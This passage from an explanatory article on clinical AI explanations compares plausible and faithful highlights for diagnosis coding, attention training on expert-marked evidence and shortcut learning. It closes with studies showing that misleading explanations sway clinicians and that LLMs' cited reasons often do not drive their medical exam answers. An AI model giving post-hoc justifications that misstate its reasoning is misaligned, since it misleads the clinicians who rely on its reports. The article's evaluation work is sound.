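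Some of the remaining mismatches are more useful to an engineer than a match would be. The models highlighted "acyclovir", an antiviral drug, along with "shingles", and "anxiety" along with "depression" for a code that covers only depression. Beckh and colleagues suggest that these may be unwanted correlations. If the model does use "anxiety" to predict depression, the highlight is faithful, and removing it to improve the plausibility score would hide the model's use of that word.

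### What a reviewer needs

There is still a good case for giving coders plausible highlights. A coder has to decide whether the note documents a condition, and when the code is correct, a passage documenting the condition is enough, whatever the model relied on. If the model assigns diabetes because of the Larkfield Clinic's name and the software shows "T2DM, on metformin", the coder can read that passage and correctly accept the code. With the faithful highlight, "Larkfield", the coder would have to search the whole note by hand.

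Plausible evidence becomes a problem when the code is wrong, as it was for the Larkfield patient who took metformin for another condition. A highlighter built to be plausible will still select the text that best supports the code, and a hurried coder may accept that evidence.

Plausibility scores almost inevitably miss this failure, because experts mark evidence only for codes they consider correct. This leaves nothing to compare with the highlight for a code that the model assigned by mistake. Beckh and colleagues left those codes out for this reason, and recommend at least reporting how many there are. They did include codes that the model had missed. The model trained with marked evidence had predicted the code in only 374 of the 586 cases, so more than a third of the highlights in the test were for codes that a coder using the software would not have seen.

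Some codes have no supporting evidence in the note. The RD-IV-10 annotators found nothing to support a history of nicotine dependence in 20 of the notes with that code. Li and colleagues attribute most unsupported codes to mistakes in the original coding, although the evidence may also have been in another document. In *From Documents to Spans*, the language model found no evidence for 20.6% of code assignments. A classifier that predicts such a code must be using something else, perhaps "emphysema" in the case of smoking, so a faithful highlight has no marked evidence to match.

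However, a faithful highlight won't always expose a mistake. If a model ignores the "no" in "no pneumonia", its prediction may depend on the word "pneumonia", and highlighting that word will look reasonable even though the predicted code is wrong.

Software could show both kinds of evidence, labelling one passage as support for the code and another as the words the model relied on. A large mismatch would be a reason to check the code more carefully.

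### Training the model to attend to marked words

If plausible and faithful highlights differ, one remedy is to train the model to rely on the words that experts mark. Cheng and colleagues tried this with EffectiveCAN, a convolutional coding model with label-wise attention. They added a second term to the training error:

$$L = L_{\text{codes}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}(a, e)$$

Here $L_{\text{codes}}$ is the usual error in the predicted codes, $a$ is the attention over the tokens and $e$ is the marked evidence. $L_{\text{KL}}$ grows as the attention moves away from the evidence, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

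Training on evidence from 181 charts raised the attention's token F1 on the test notes from 36.2% to 43.0%. Recall rose from 33.2% to 46.3%, while precision barely changed. The F1 of the predicted codes also barely changed, going from 58.3% to 58.1% on the development notes.

The highlights clearly changed, but these results don't show whether the model now bases its predictions on different information. The extra term controls where the attention goes, but the encoder has already mixed information between positions before attention is applied. A model could learn to copy information about "Larkfield" to the position of a nearby "metformin" and attend to it there. The attention would then match the expert's marking perfectly, but the predicted code would still depend on the clinic.

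Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) examined this kind of training in text classifiers more generally in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. Earlier studies had mostly checked the attribution method that the training had adjusted, whose explanations are bound to look more human afterwards. Other methods may show that the model relies on different words. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that previous work overstated the link between this training and reliance on plausible words.

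Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, added a control that earlier work lacked. They trained some models to attend to words that people had marked and others to attend to randomly chosen words. On sentiment, hate speech and stance detection, training on random words often improved accuracy about as much as training on marked words. Attention shifted towards the marked words, but SHAP explanations did not shift in the same way. The researchers suspect that the training helps mainly by adding noise, which reduces overfitting.

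In a further experiment, the models' decisions did change. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered the punctuation in up to 75% of 500 film reviews, so that exclamation marks indicated a positive review and question marks a negative one. They then tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the opposite punctuation. The table shows F1 for the 75% condition, with one type of attention training for each model.

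| Attention training | BERT, unaltered | BERT, opposite | DeBERTa, unaltered | DeBERTa, opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Words marked by people | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

Training BERT on marked words greatly improved its performance on ordinary reviews, so the model must have learned to make better use of the text. But when the punctuation contradicted the text, BERT still followed the punctuation almost every time. In DeBERTa, a later model, the training reduced this reliance on punctuation but did not eliminate it. Training on marked evidence can therefore weaken a shortcut without removing it, at least in short texts where marked words make up much of the input.

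The effect may be smaller in discharge summaries, where the marked words are a tiny share of the text. Li and colleagues trained PLM-ICD's attention on Gemini's passages for about 83,000 notes, and its token F1 with 50 tokens rose only from 9.5% to 10.6%. Plausible highlights may not require marked evidence, since Edin and colleagues got comparable highlights by combining AttInGrad with robust training.

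A hospital could test for the shortcut directly by swapping the clinic names in a set of notes and counting how many diabetes codes change, both for a model trained with marked evidence and for one trained without it. A lower count for the model trained with marked evidence would show that the training had changed what the model uses, which can't be shown by a better match with the experts' marking.

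### Good explanations of wrong advice

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, measured how explanations affect clinicians when an AI system's advice is wrong. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to review 80 chest X-rays each. The system suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each suggestion came with no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation, or both.

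Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations into four types:

| | AI advice wrong | AI advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation rated lower | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation rated higher | Misleading | Convincing |

The misleading cases, where the AI's advice was wrong but its explanation was relatively correct, matter most here. In these cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI when they saw a written explanation than when they saw none. Heatmaps, the closest counterpart to highlighted words, had a similar but weaker effect. Participants' accuracy fell by 4.9% when the quality of the heatmap didn't match that of the advice, which includes both the misleading and the confusing cases.

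Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They ranked written explanations highest and heatmaps lowest. They also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although all the systems were equally accurate. When the advice was wrong, participants did worse with written explanations than with heatmaps.

The study supports the worry about plausible highlights only indirectly. The radiologists rated clinical correctness, which Kayser and colleagues distinguish from both plausibility and faithfulness, and nobody tested whether the explanations were faithful. Explanations helped when their quality matched the quality of the advice. Faithful highlights would help in this way only if they usually looked bad when the code was wrong, and the pneumonia example shows that they sometimes wouldn't. Reading X-rays also differs from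 checking codes, because a coder can compare a highlight with the rest of the note.

### Do the cited concepts drive the answer?

Written explanations from language models can sound convincing enough that a reader may not think to test them. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did so with six models on 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam. Each model chose an answer and listed the key clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then removed one cited concept at a time from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed. The score for a question $q$ is

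$$\text{CFS}(q) = \frac{\left|\{c \in C : A(q \setminus c) \neq A(q)\}\right|}{|C|}$$

where $C$ is the set of cited concepts and $A$ is the model's answer. On average, only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed. The share depended on the type of concept:

| Type of concept | Share whose removal changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Symptom | 19.2% |
| Pathology | 21.2% |
| Diagnostic | 26.1% |
| Treatment | 31.1% |
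| Anatomy | 31.8% |

Bolla and colleagues advise particular caution with explanations based on symptoms. Simple rules sorted the concepts and may have misplaced some. Even for anatomy, about two-thirds of the removals made no difference.

The models may still have used the other 76.7%. An exam question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may leave the answer unchanged even if the model used it, just as removing one mention of hypertension may leave a code in place. Cited concepts were causal less often for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), and Bolla and colleagues suggest this is because models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. The difference could also arise because questions with many clues are easier to answer, and removing one clue is less likely to change the answer.

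Random variation may account for some of the changes that counted as causal. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, OpenBioLLM gave a consistent answer in only 73% of runs on average. If its answers varied as much in the removal test, about 27% would have changed with nothing removed, which is close to its score of 28%. MedGemma was 96% consistent and scored 23%, so chance would explain much less of its score. The study's worked example also counts "DiGeorge syndrome" as causal, although the printed case, which may be abridged, never mentions it.

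The test needs two baselines to tell these explanations apart. Repeating the unchanged question would show how often the answer varies by itself, and removing concepts the model didn't cite would show whether the cited ones affect the answer more than the rest of the question does.
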